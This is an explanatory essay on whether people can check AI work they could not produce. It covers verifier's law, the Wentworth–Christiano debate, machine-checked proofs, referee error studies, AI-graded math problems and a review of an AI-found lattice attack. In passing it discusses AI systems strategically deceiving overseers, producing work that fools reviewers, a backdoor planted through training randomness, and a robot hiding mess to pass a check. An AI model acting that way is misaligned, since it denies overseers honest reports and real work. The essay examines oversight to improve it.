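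### Why AI does best where checking is easy

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Developers can use reinforcement learning only where they can score a system's attempts. A task is ideal for this when everybody agrees on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many can be checked at once, and the score closely tracks real quality and ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

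Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better solutions by guessing and checking. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. Wei expected AI to solve every solvable problem of this type within a few years.

People can also make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. With an answer key or a good set of test cases, they can grade any number of attempts quickly. This saves experts' time, but somebody qualified still has to write the key or the tests.

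If Wei is right, this is why AI has most clearly surpassed people at work that is easy to check. Those successes are therefore weak evidence of how well people would judge superhuman work of other kinds.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the optimists' intuition comes from a biased sample of problems. NP is by definition a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The belief that P and NP differ is therefore only a belief that some of these easily checked problems are harder to solve than to check.

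Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops. Anyone can write a program that prints one word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts. Even a short program can be very hard to check, such as one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one.

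Christiano replies that people who delegate work don't need to be able to judge everything they might receive. Someone who asks for a program that halts and gets the one about arithmetic can send it back and ask for another. He compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is 6.0000001 inches tall, confirming its height would take very precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means, but the customer can ask for a taller pile.

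Sending back every doubtful submission works when there are many acceptable answers and the judge needs only one. It works badly for a particular claim that is true but has no simple proof, because the judge will reject that claim too. The judge also has to notice that a submission is doubtful, and the dangerous submissions are those that only look simple.

Wentworth and Christiano then argued about software security, where somebody may be hiding a flaw. Wentworth says that writing secure software is easier than confirming that somebody else's program has no flaws. Christiano says this is because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the reviewer has to look everywhere. But he thinks his principle still helps, because a flaw that is hard to find is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. People could therefore use other AI systems to look for flaws and judge only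 what those systems report, which is part of the reasoning behind debate between AI systems.

Christiano looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognize the attacks fairly quickly once they knew where to look. He challenged Wentworth to produce a vulnerability that is hard to recognize even after someone has explained it. Wentworth answered that if harder examples existed, people would mostly fail to notice them. He also pointed to juries, which he considers wildly unreliable even though each side's lawyer points out the flaws in the other's case.

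Christiano responded that researchers can look for flaws that take one hour to confirm, or ten, or a hundred, and see how common they are. If a reviewer can't follow the explanation of a flaw, the person who found it can prove the flaw is real by using it to attack the software successfully. Juries have no comparable proof, which may be why they do worse than code reviewers.

The two also disagree about how reliable a judge has to be. Wentworth says reviewing seems easy only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. If missing an error in a paper meant a death sentence, he argues, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano replies that if making an error meant a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He thinks a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough to make delegating to AI worthwhile. That seems right where people can recover from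 being fooled a few times before they catch the fraud, but wrong where the first failure would be irreversible.

### Refrigerators and contractors

Much everyday work comes without a certificate. Wentworth imagines trying to buy the refrigerator that best fits his long-term values. He can't write a test that only the right refrigerator would pass. Even a mathematical proof that one refrigerator was best wouldn't help, since he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were correct.

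A contractor who delivers part of an app presents a similar problem. Tools can prove that code meets a specification, but Wentworth thinks that writing down exactly what he wants would take at least as much work as writing the code. A security expert would also distrust the assumptions behind the proof.

One critic objected that choosing a refrigerator is not a computational problem, so the example has no bearing on NP. That is true, but it does little to support the view that checking stays easier than producing. The buyer doesn't know what to check, and theorems about how much computation checking takes can't help him with that.

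Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, extends the point to most of the things in his house. He says that if he researched one of them thoroughly, he would usually find faults that buyers overlook and that would have been worth paying to fix. Several commenters replied that he was attacking the wrong claim, because noticing a refrigerator's faults may be hard and still be far easier than building a better one. One commenter added that Christiano doesn't think checking is generally easy, and thinks it's hard to tell whether someone is good at their job.

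The replies are right about what Christiano claimed, but a person can find work much easier to check than to produce and still misjudge it too often to count as a qualified judge. Wentworth makes the related point that if people's survival depends on verifying one property of an AI system and they can't, being able to verify all the others doesn't help. One of his candidates for that property is strategic deception, in which a system deliberately misleads its overseers. A commenter answered that some of the many forms of deception can be detected, and that developers who caught the simpler ones could stop or change the training before the subtler ones appeared.

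### Is it easier to fool the judge?

In the forum discussion of Leike's proposal, Wentworth objected that choosing research by how good it looks also favours research that fools the reviewer. He argued that only a tiny fraction of all possible ten-page proposals that look good to a reviewer really are good, because being good is an additional and very demanding requirement. Another participant illustrated this with invented numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ proposals look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct, a promising proposal picked at random has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of being correct. Longer review would help, but even if five years of review by Christiano cut the number of promising proposals to 2¹⁵⁰, there would still be about a quadrillion wrong ones for each correct one.

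Christiano replied that the same count applies to human authors. Nearly all the documents that could persuade a reviewer are bad, yet people produce good research because they don't pick documents at random. He suggests thinking about delegating to a capable person without scruples. Such a person will find it easier to fool the reviewer if the evaluation is short, but Christiano thinks it "rapidly becomes easier to just do good work" if the evaluation is long and well-informed critics look for holes. He adds that this depends on the kind of work. He thinks recognizing good work is far easier than producing it in mathematics, physics and computer science, and puts alignment research somewhere in the middle.

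Christiano is right that counting documents proves little. But he offers only his judgment on how fast honest work becomes the easier option, which is an empirical question.

Leike himself claimed less in this discussion. He thought people probably couldn't avoid accepting some bad proposals, but hoped AI assistance would improve their evaluation enough. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) says many current methods work because people can still read and understand what models produce. He reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", even though his team's scalable oversight work focused on them for much of 2025.

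He now aims to build a model about as good as people at alignment research, which could then work out how to align more capable systems. He expects people to be able to follow such a model's work because it is in their own field. At first, this plan hardly needs checking to be easier than producing, so it could succeed even if people turn out to be poor judges of work far beyond their own ability.

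### When the advantage is large, small or negative

Checking has the largest advantage over producing when the question is exact and the answer comes with a certificate that is easy to check. The advantage can also be large without a certificate if experts in the field already know what good work looks like, but gaining that knowledge can take more effort than the work itself. One participant in the forum discussion roughly guessed that cryptographers put about ten times as much effort into learning to recognize a good cipher, largely by discovering attacks, as into designing AES, a widely used cipher. When AI opens up a new area, nobody has yet learned what good work there looks like.

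Checking is only slightly easier than producing when the checker has to retrace the producer's steps. Wei gives two examples where checking takes about as long as doing the work: adding two 900-digit numbers and following someone else's data-processing code. If each step also takes rare skill to follow, few people besides those who could have produced the work will be able to judge it.

Checking is harder than producing when people can do good work of some kind but can't recognize it in others' work. This often happens when a claim covers many cases. Wei notes that it takes a moment to recommend eating only bison and broccoli, but years to find out whether that is good for people in general. It also happens when the producer may be hostile. Leike concedes that if code might be malicious and reviewers can't safely run it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.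 He also warns that someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in a model, and that a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it.

Changing the form of the work can make checking much easier than producing, even where it was harder before. Leike told an audience in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. A listener pointed out that digital signatures are the opposite, because they are very hard to produce without the secret key but anyone can verify them. AI systems can write mathematical proofs in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check them, but nobody has found an equivalent for choosing a refrigerator.

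## Two further views: replacing the human judge, and insisting on understanding

Pessimists and optimists about checking both assume that a person has to judge AI work, but they disagree about how long people will be able to. Some people reject that assumption and don't mind if no qualified judges are left, as long as a proof checker, an experiment or a later outcome can settle whether the work is right. Others think a machine's verdict isn't enough, even if it's correct, because a result hasn't been judged until somebody understands it.

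### Letting instruments decide

People have long relied on instruments for measurements they can't make unaided, such as telling the time to a millionth of a second, and the lack of people who can do this doesn't worry anyone. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a similar example in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Working out the exact time and a ship's longitude was once a major scientific challenge, but atomic clocks and GPS now do both for people with no expertise.

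In these cases, people judge the instrument instead of each reading. They can test a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, compare it with thermometers that work differently, and then rely on readings they couldn't confirm by touch.

For AI work, the clearest example of such an instrument is the proof checker. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) starts from the definition of proof that David Hilbert gave about a century ago. A proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". The definition doesn't mention a reader. To check a derived line, a program finds the two earlier lines and compares symbols, which takes no more insight on line ten million than on line ten. The checker can therefore be far less capable than whoever found the proof.

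Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what kind of knowledge such a check provides. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Their computer spent more than a month working through 1,834 cases. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko thought this made the theorem empirical knowledge, like a result from laboratory equipment, because believing it meant trusting carefully written programs to be reliable.

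Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, side instead with Tyler Burge, who compares the computer to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a step that morning continues the proof without first running experiments on the reliability of memory. Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way, because it did what they would have done and they understood how it worked.

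Duede and Davey don't extend this trust to a neural network, because nobody can say what method a trained network follows. Even if it had never made a mistake, we would have only its track record to rely on, as with a genius whose explanations nobody can follow. But if the network writes a formal proof and a checker that people understand accepts it, Duede and Davey think we know the theorem on purely rational grounds, even if no human could ever get through the proof. The case for replacing the human judge doesn't depend on their being right about this. If Tymoczko is right instead, the theorem is still as well established as other things we learn from reliable instruments.

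### Choosing the question

Anyone who replaces the human judge with an instrument assumes that it tests the right thing. A proof checker tests a proof only against the formal statement it is given, whereas a referee may notice that the proof answers a different question from the one the field was asking. Similarly, an office-cleaning robot that is tested on whether any mess is visible can pass by hiding the mess under a rug.

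Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, writes that mathematicians are used to being "telescope and astronomer in one" and that AI is changing this. Somebody still has to choose which questions to investigate, but that can be a much smaller job than judging the whole work, since a theorem may take a few lines to state and millions to prove. *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (Lehalle, 2026) quotes the mathematician André Joyal, who in 2018 looked forward to referees leaving correctness to the computer and deciding only whether a result is interesting, which he called "a better kind of thing to do".

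According to Lehalle, referees already spend much of their effort on such matters, because most mathematics papers don't settle a question the field had agreed was important. Mathematicians therefore have to argue that their problem and approach are worthwhile. The main dispute over one of Lehalle's own papers was whether to split it in two, and the main dispute over another was which branch of mathematics to write the argument in, but nobody questioned the proofs. An instrument can't settle disputes like these. The case for replacing the judge is better for problems such as the Riemann hypothesis, where mathematicians agreed on the question and its importance long before anyone had an answer.

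### Proof as a social process

The best-known argument that a formal check can't replace human readers predates modern AI. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) attacked formal verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that a program does what it should. Supporters of formal verification wanted programming to become more like mathematics. De Millo and colleagues replied that mathematicians don't gain confidence from long chains of formal logic.

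In their account, a proof is a message and "only one step in the direction of confidence". A mathematician explains it to colleagues, who may lose interest or find a flaw in it. If it survives, it goes to referees and then to a wider audience. Readers put it in their own words, generalize it, use it in other proofs and connect it to other fields. Mathematicians become more confident in the theorem as it survives these tests.

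De Millo and colleagues give many examples of mathematicians checking each other's work. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In another case, an American group and a Japanese group announced contradictory results in topology and exchanged proofs, but neither could find the other's error. The Japanese group backed down only after a third group produced a new proof that agreed with the American one. A long formal verification can't go through this process because nobody can really read it, so people believe it "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all".

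A *Letter to the Editor* answered the paper later that year. Its writer thought De Millo and colleagues had made some excellent observations but had set up a false choice between ignoring verification completely and accepting a version of it that only its most naive supporters defended.

The examples De Millo and colleagues give also weaken their argument. Human readers missed the error in Kempe's proof for eleven years, and the topologists couldn't settle their dispute by reading. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty proof in each case, if anyone had been able to write it out formally. De Millo and colleagues expected that almost no theorem would ever get a formal proof, which was reasonable in 1979, but AI systems now write such proofs by the hundred. The paper describes well how mathematicians came to trust theorems when they had no other way, but it doesn't show that no other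 way is possible.

### Specification, regress and utility

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, 162 of them with proofs checked in Lean. DeMillo and Lipton, two of the three people who wrote the 1979 paper, responded the next month with *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). It argues, under the headings of specification, regress and utility, that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all".

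Specification is the problem of asking the right question. In about 1750 Leonhard Euler proved that if you count the corners of a solid with flat faces, subtract its edges and add its faces, you get 2. For a cube, that is 8 − 12 + 6. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. Euler had simpler solids in mind, and mathematicians took another hundred years to say exactly which ones. DeMillo and Lipton fear that an AI system writing its own formal statements will prove something subtly different from what people asked, and that mathematicians will have to spend days going through its definitions.

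This is their best argument, because it applies even if the proof checker works perfectly. But it applies much more to some theorems than others. Experts can check a short statement built from standard definitions fairly easily. Human proofs can also contain the same mistake, as Euler's did.

DeMillo and Lipton raise the problem of regress, asking who checks the checker. Trusting a proof in Lean means trusting Lean's kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system it runs on, and people found bugs in Lean itself in 2026. Human review has the same problem, because a referee relies on memory, on other people's theorems and on the care of the referees who checked those theorems. Every proof requires trusting something, so that alone can't be a reason to reject one. It's more useful to ask how often each kind of check fails.

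Under the heading of utility, DeMillo and Lipton say that even if the statement is right and the software is perfect, a machine-checked proof conveys a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". They call its usefulness "effectively zero" if a graduate student can't get a new idea from it. They add that theorems of the form "if this conjecture is true, then so is that" remain valid whether or not the conjecture is true. That is correct, but anyone who wants to use the conclusion has to know that the conjecture holds. Researchers who learn that a statement has been verified can also stop looking for a counterexample.

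DeMillo and Lipton would allow machine-checked proofs, which they compare to long, boring calculations, but they propose a test. An AI company should pick one theorem and send somebody to explain it, defend its definitions and answer questions at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which lets people present almost any reasonable result. This would be a good test of whether anyone understands the result, but a poor test of whether it is correct. The 1979 paper itself recounts that G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood presented their first joint result to the London Mathematical Society in 1911 and discovered only afterwards that the proof was wrong.

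### Certificates and authority

A mathematical proof lets readers believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can check every step by themselves. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof can do this only if people can understand it and share it with one another.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes a similar complaint in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". The essay contrasts it with an exercise from the mathematician David Bessis, in which people try to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points and soon become convinced that it can't happen. A certificate from Lean replaces the sceptical reader but doesn't give anyone that kind of conviction.

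Lean is an unusual authority, however, because anyone can repeat its checks. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes downloading all of OpenAI's Lean proofs and checking them for internal consistency without understanding any of them, which required trusting Lean but not OpenAI.

Nguyen points out that mathematicians also routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, and that no individual can fully absorb the thousands of pages behind the classification of finite simple groups, a famous result in algebra. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians have to trust each other in practice, but they care that a person could, in principle, go back and check. In an earlier paper, however, Duede and Davey argue that we can know a theorem even when no person could check its proof.

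These positions fit together if truth and understanding are separate goods. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, said of the Riemann proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", taking for granted that it is true. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that a proof can be formally correct without doing what mathematicians need proofs for, and that some incorrect proofs have been exceptionally valuable. They don't think producing correct proofs is by itself a contribution to mathematics.

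Weatherall and Wolfson also say that formal correctness matches mathematicians' own standards because logicians designed it to. That gives us a reason to trust proof checkers on whether a theorem is true, even if truth is only part of what mathematicians want.

The view that nobody has judged a result until somebody understands it is even harder to defend outside mathematics. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years, with good evidence that it relieved pain, before anyone worked out how it did so.

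### The mathematicians' declaration

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The winners included Pierre Deligne, Peter Scholze, Terence Tao and Maryna Viazovska. By 16 September the declaration had more than 7,200 signatures. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao's name stood out because he had long been optimistic about AI in mathematics and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months before.

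The declaration calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign that somebody had new ideas, which then went through the stages of acceptance that Tao describes. The signatories worry that companies racing to solve problems will produce answers without this process, and that a flood of "true/false" statements "could destroy fertile ground". They also object to rushed announcements that don't credit earlier work. They claim much less than DeMillo and Lipton, since they don't say that AI's results are wrong or that nobody knows whether they are right.

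Another essay from that month, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), asks mathematicians not to accept an AI proof until someone has explained it. But they could accept that a theorem is true and still consider the work on it unfinished.

Tim Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) explains that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, while others mainly want to understand and value solving problems as a means to that. He didn't want to tell the problem-solvers, including himself, that their attitude is wrong. M. Levent Doğan, whose reply to the declaration appeared alongside Nguyen's, agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving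 theorems and remain unable to explain them.

People also disagree about whether an unexplained answer helps people understand why it is true. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, expects it to help, because people who know that a result is true can look for the reason without worrying that they are wasting their time. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls an experience that suggests the opposite. He announced a theorem on the last slide of a conference talk and never wrote up the proof, and he thinks that claiming the result "killed the incentive" for anyone else to do it. This is only one anecdote, and a machine-checked proof, unlike a bare announcement, gives people something to work from.

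### Where the four views part

Evidence can't settle whether mathematicians should care more about truth or about understanding. But the disagreements between the four views also turn on questions of fact:

1. How accurately do referees judge work they could not have produced? Pessimists expect their accuracy to collapse soon above their own level, and optimists expect it to hold up much further.
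2. How much important work can a proof checker, an experiment or a later outcome settle? Instruments can replace human judges only for that work.
3. How often do people put the wrong question to an instrument without noticing? DeMillo and Lipton expect this to be common in AI mathematics.
4. Can AI systems help people judge work beyond their own ability? Optimists are counting on it, while pessimists expect the assistants to share the blind spots of the systems they check.
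5. Do people eventually understand results they couldn't judge at first, and does already having the answer speed this up or slow it down? The signatories of the declaration fear that AI's answers will get in the way.

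## Can referees judge work they could not have produced?

Journals regularly ask people to referee papers they could not have written. The pessimists' first premise is that judging work takes nearly as much skill as producing it. If that were true, these referees would mostly fail, so their record tests the premise.

### Fluency without the skill

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, has spent decades among physicists who look for gravitational waves. He has never worked as a physicist, but he talked with them for so long that he could follow their disputes and join in. Collins and his colleague Robert Evans call this "interactional expertise", meaning fluency in a field's language without the ability to do its work. They call the ability to do the work "contributory expertise".

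Collins tested his own fluency with a version of Alan Turing's imitation game. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions about the field, and Collins and a second physicist answered them. Nine other physicists from the field compared the two sets of answers and tried to pick out the real physicist. *Nature* reported in 2006 that seven couldn't tell and the other two chose Collins.

Related experiments by Collins, Evans and colleagues suggest that this fluency comes from long immersion. Colour-blind people, who grow up surrounded by talk about colour, could usually pass as people with normal colour vision. People without perfect pitch, who rarely hear much about it, mostly failed to pass as having it.

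Collins argues that referees and committees rely on interactional expertise whenever they assess work outside their own narrow specialty. It probably helps them tell which claims a field would take seriously. But the physicists were judging how well Collins talked about their subject, and talking well about it is a different task from finding a wrong step in a new calculation. A judge also has to learn the field's language from people who do the work. If only AI systems did the work, the judge would have to learn from the systems being judged.

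### Choosing between two experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice, who knows even less, can choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice can't check their technical claims, but Goldman lists five other kinds of evidence: how the experts argue, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, any interests or biases that might sway them, and how often they have been right.

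Most of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, but the first may only be better at debating. Agreement among a large majority of experts is strong evidence only if they made up their minds at least partly independently.

Goldman puts more trust in track records. Only an astronomer can predict the date of an eclipse a century ahead, but on that day anybody can look up and see whether the astronomer was right. A novice can therefore learn who is reliable without learning any astronomy.

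An AI system can build up the same kind of record, but only on work that somebody or something can check. If we use that record to trust the system on harder work, we are assuming it is about as reliable there. And even if we choose the better of two experts, both could be wrong.

### Fermat and Kepler

In June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. He had worked on it for seven years, mostly in secret, and nobody else was close to a proof. Barry Mazur, the editor who handled the manuscript, divided its roughly 200 pages among six referees.

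Simon Singh describes the refereeing of Wiles's proof in *Fermat's Last Theorem* (1997). One of the referees, Nick Katz, spent the summer going through his chapter of the proof line by line with help from Luc Illusie, and emailed Wiles whenever he couldn't see why a step was true. Wiles dealt with most of the questions quickly, but in August Katz asked one that Wiles couldn't answer. The proof needed an upper limit on the size of a certain algebraic object, and Wiles's method didn't establish one. Wiles needed another year, and help from his former student Richard Taylor, to get around the gap.

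Katz found a gap that Wiles had missed, in a proof that Katz had not been able to produce. To find it, he had to understand what each step claimed and keep asking questions until he was satisfied, but he didn't have to know how to fill the gap or even whether the theorem was true. He had sat through Wiles's lectures on this material that spring without noticing the problem. His knowledge of the subject had hardly changed by August, so he probably found the gap because he was reading more closely.

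The referees of another famous proof couldn't read all of it that closely. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. The proof had some 250 pages of text and relied on about three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of 12 referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth.

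The panel ran a seminar on the proof and spent more than four years on it. The referees checked many individual claims and found them correct, and Fejes Tóth reported that they were 99% certain the whole proof was correct. But they couldn't certify it, and the journal's editor, Robert MacPherson, wrote to Hales that they never would, because "they have run out of energy to devote to the problem". The journal published the paper anyway in 2005, and a computer-checked proof later confirmed the theorem.

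Hales's referees had too much to check, though they seem to have had enough skill, judging by the claims they did check. The 99% figure only expressed their confidence, since nobody had a hundred similar proofs on which to test the panel.

### Errors planted on purpose

To measure how often referees miss errors, medical journals have sent them papers with errors deliberately added. Famous cases can't show this rate, because we hear only about the errors that somebody eventually found.

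In a study published in 1998, Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or asking reviewers to sign their reports, made no significant difference to how many they found.

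In a larger experiment, published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent 607 reviewers for the same journal three papers each, one after another, with nine major errors planted in every paper. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, about 30% of those planted. Training some of the reviewers between papers had only a small effect.

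These reviewers knew medical research, and many could presumably have carried out studies like the ones they were reading. So being able to produce a kind of work doesn't make someone good at finding its faults. The outlook for human judges is worse in one way, because referees miss most errors even in work at their own level. But this also suggests that some failures people blame on difficulty have more to do with how carefully referees read.

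Adding referees ought to help. If each independently finds 30% of the errors, the chance that three referees all miss a given error is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so together they find about 66%.

The gain shrinks if the referees share blind spots. Suppose half of the errors are invisible to everyone, and each referee has a 60% chance of finding any of the others. Each referee still finds 30% overall, but a larger panel does much worse than before:

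| Number of referees | Errors found if all are equally visible | Errors found if half are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

In the extreme case, if all the referees notice exactly the same errors, ten find no more than one does. Schroter and colleagues' results show that reviewers notice some errors more often than others. Among reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper, more than 60% noticed that its authors had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, about twice the average rate for major errors.

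A referee who misses most errors can still be good at rejecting bad papers, because finding one serious error may be enough. A referee who catches 30% of errors has a 96% chance of finding at least one in a paper with nine independent errors, but only a 30% chance in a paper with one. As AI systems make fewer mistakes, more of their flawed work will contain only one error, and referees will miss a larger share of it even if each error is no harder to see.

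### Thirty referees at Harvard

First Proof used much better-prepared referees to judge AI work. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians assessed 39 solutions by four AI systems to the project's ten research problems. One solution was missing because of a technical failure. The editors replaced the systems' names with random animal names and gave each solution to two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked.

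The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. They could ask one another to clarify a mathematical point but had to reach their own verdicts. The editors combined these into a single decision by 8 June. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, refereeing a typical proof takes half a year or more. The project paid the referees because grading AI solutions is "kind of a painful, thankless task", as the organizer Lauren Williams put it.

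According to the decisions published by Abouzaid and colleagues, five solutions passed as essentially flawless and 12 passed but needed minor revisions. Three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected the other 19.

The referees caught some well-hidden errors. One problem asked whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-run pattern. A system presented a proof as complete, but the crucial step treated a theorem that holds "almost everywhere" as if it held everywhere. The report says that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating this error, and all three referees rejected the solution. On a geometry problem, another solution cited a theorem from an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The supposed theorem was practically the statement the system had to prove. Guth's paper contains nothing of the kind, and all three referees noticed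 the error.

The referees also recognized good work that differed from the solution they knew. A different system solved the random-process problem with a new approach and proved a stronger intermediate result than the human authors had. All three called its proof essentially flawless.

Other solutions were harder to judge. On a problem in tropical geometry, which studies simplified versions of algebraic shapes, the referees debated whether to reject one solution or ask for major revisions. It relied on a "fact" wrongly described as being in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time on how to prove it, but agreed that a proof would take substantial work. The editors rejected the solution. On a problem about operator algebras, one referee rated a solution "between requiring major revisions and outright rejection", and the editors settled on major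 revisions.

Neither of those solutions would have passed anyway, but Scientific American reports that others were so close to the pass mark that the best system's score was "six or seven" out of ten. Some passes also depended on what counted as an answer. One problem is to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality holds. Nobody knows the full answer, and the contributors had proved the inequality only for probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶. An AI system proved it for a different set of values, including some that appear to be new, but missed the connection that the contributors considered their main idea. All three referees recommended minor revisions.

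These results count against the strongest form of the first premise. One of the problems took its two contributors four or five months of serious effort, yet within a few days the referees assessed three AI attempts at it and passed two. But human solutions to these problems already existed, and the reports often compare the AI solutions with them. Referees wouldn't have that guide for a result no person had reached. As with the NeurIPS reviews, judging took less time than solving but not necessarily less skill, since some of the referees might have been able to solve the problems themselves.

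It's also hard to know what the referees missed. The organizers didn't plant any errors, so there is no equivalent of the 30% figure from medicine. Missed errors are most likely in solutions like one that all three referees accepted even though one of them found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Secretly including a few correct proofs altered to contain errors would give a better idea of the panel's accuracy.

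Experts had already misjudged at least one AI proof in the project's February round. The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* describes mathematicians discussing that round's solutions on a message board. OpenAI initially believed its answer to the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after the organizers and other mathematicians commented on it.

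### The cryptographers' panel

In November 2026 a group of cryptographers had to judge a new attack that Anthropic's internal Claude model had found before any person did. The attack works on some forms of lattice cryptography, which protects secrets with hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Two US standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on such problems to resist future quantum computers. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM.

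On 16 November, Anthropic shared its results with several members of what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG lists 21 members, including some of the best-known researchers in lattice cryptography. Two weeks later, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack would take vastly more computation against the two standards than known attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. Even against the weakest versions of the standards, the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

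The attack is still a major theoretical advance, because the time it takes grows much more slowly than expected as the structures inside the lattice get larger. An invented example shows how such an attack can still be slower than the old one on small structures. Suppose the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a structure of size *n*, and the new one takes 2 to the power of 16 × (log₂ *n*)². At *n* = 65,536, the new attack takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps instead of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. But at *n* = 256, it takes 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, while the old one takes only 2²⁵⁶. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and become more secure by using more of these structures, so they never reach the sizes at which the new attack would be faster.

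The panel's main job was therefore to work out what the result meant for systems in use. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* that a formally verified proof doesn't necessarily establish the security implications people attach to it. Lean had checked Anthropic's proofs, but on 1 December Martin reported that only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers. The panel's reassurance about the standards hardly depends on that comparison, because the new attack would be even less of a threat if it didn't work as described. The panel's more positive finding, that some of the other results strengthen the case for simpler, unstructured lattices, does depend on the formal statements matching the papers.

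Trail of Bits, an outside security company, reached a similar verdict. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), it advises people who use the standards to do nothing for now. Ryan also says that cryptographers should reassess the standards' strength, and that it will take weeks or months to work out what the results mean for the standards.

The panel's members used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate how much work it would take. The margin is so large that an ordinary arithmetic error would hardly matter. Even if the estimate were a trillion times too high, correcting it would lower an exponent of more than 1,000 by only about 40. But a much better version of the attack that the panel and its AI models missed could matter a great deal. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon and leaves open whether that will make the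 standards any easier to break.

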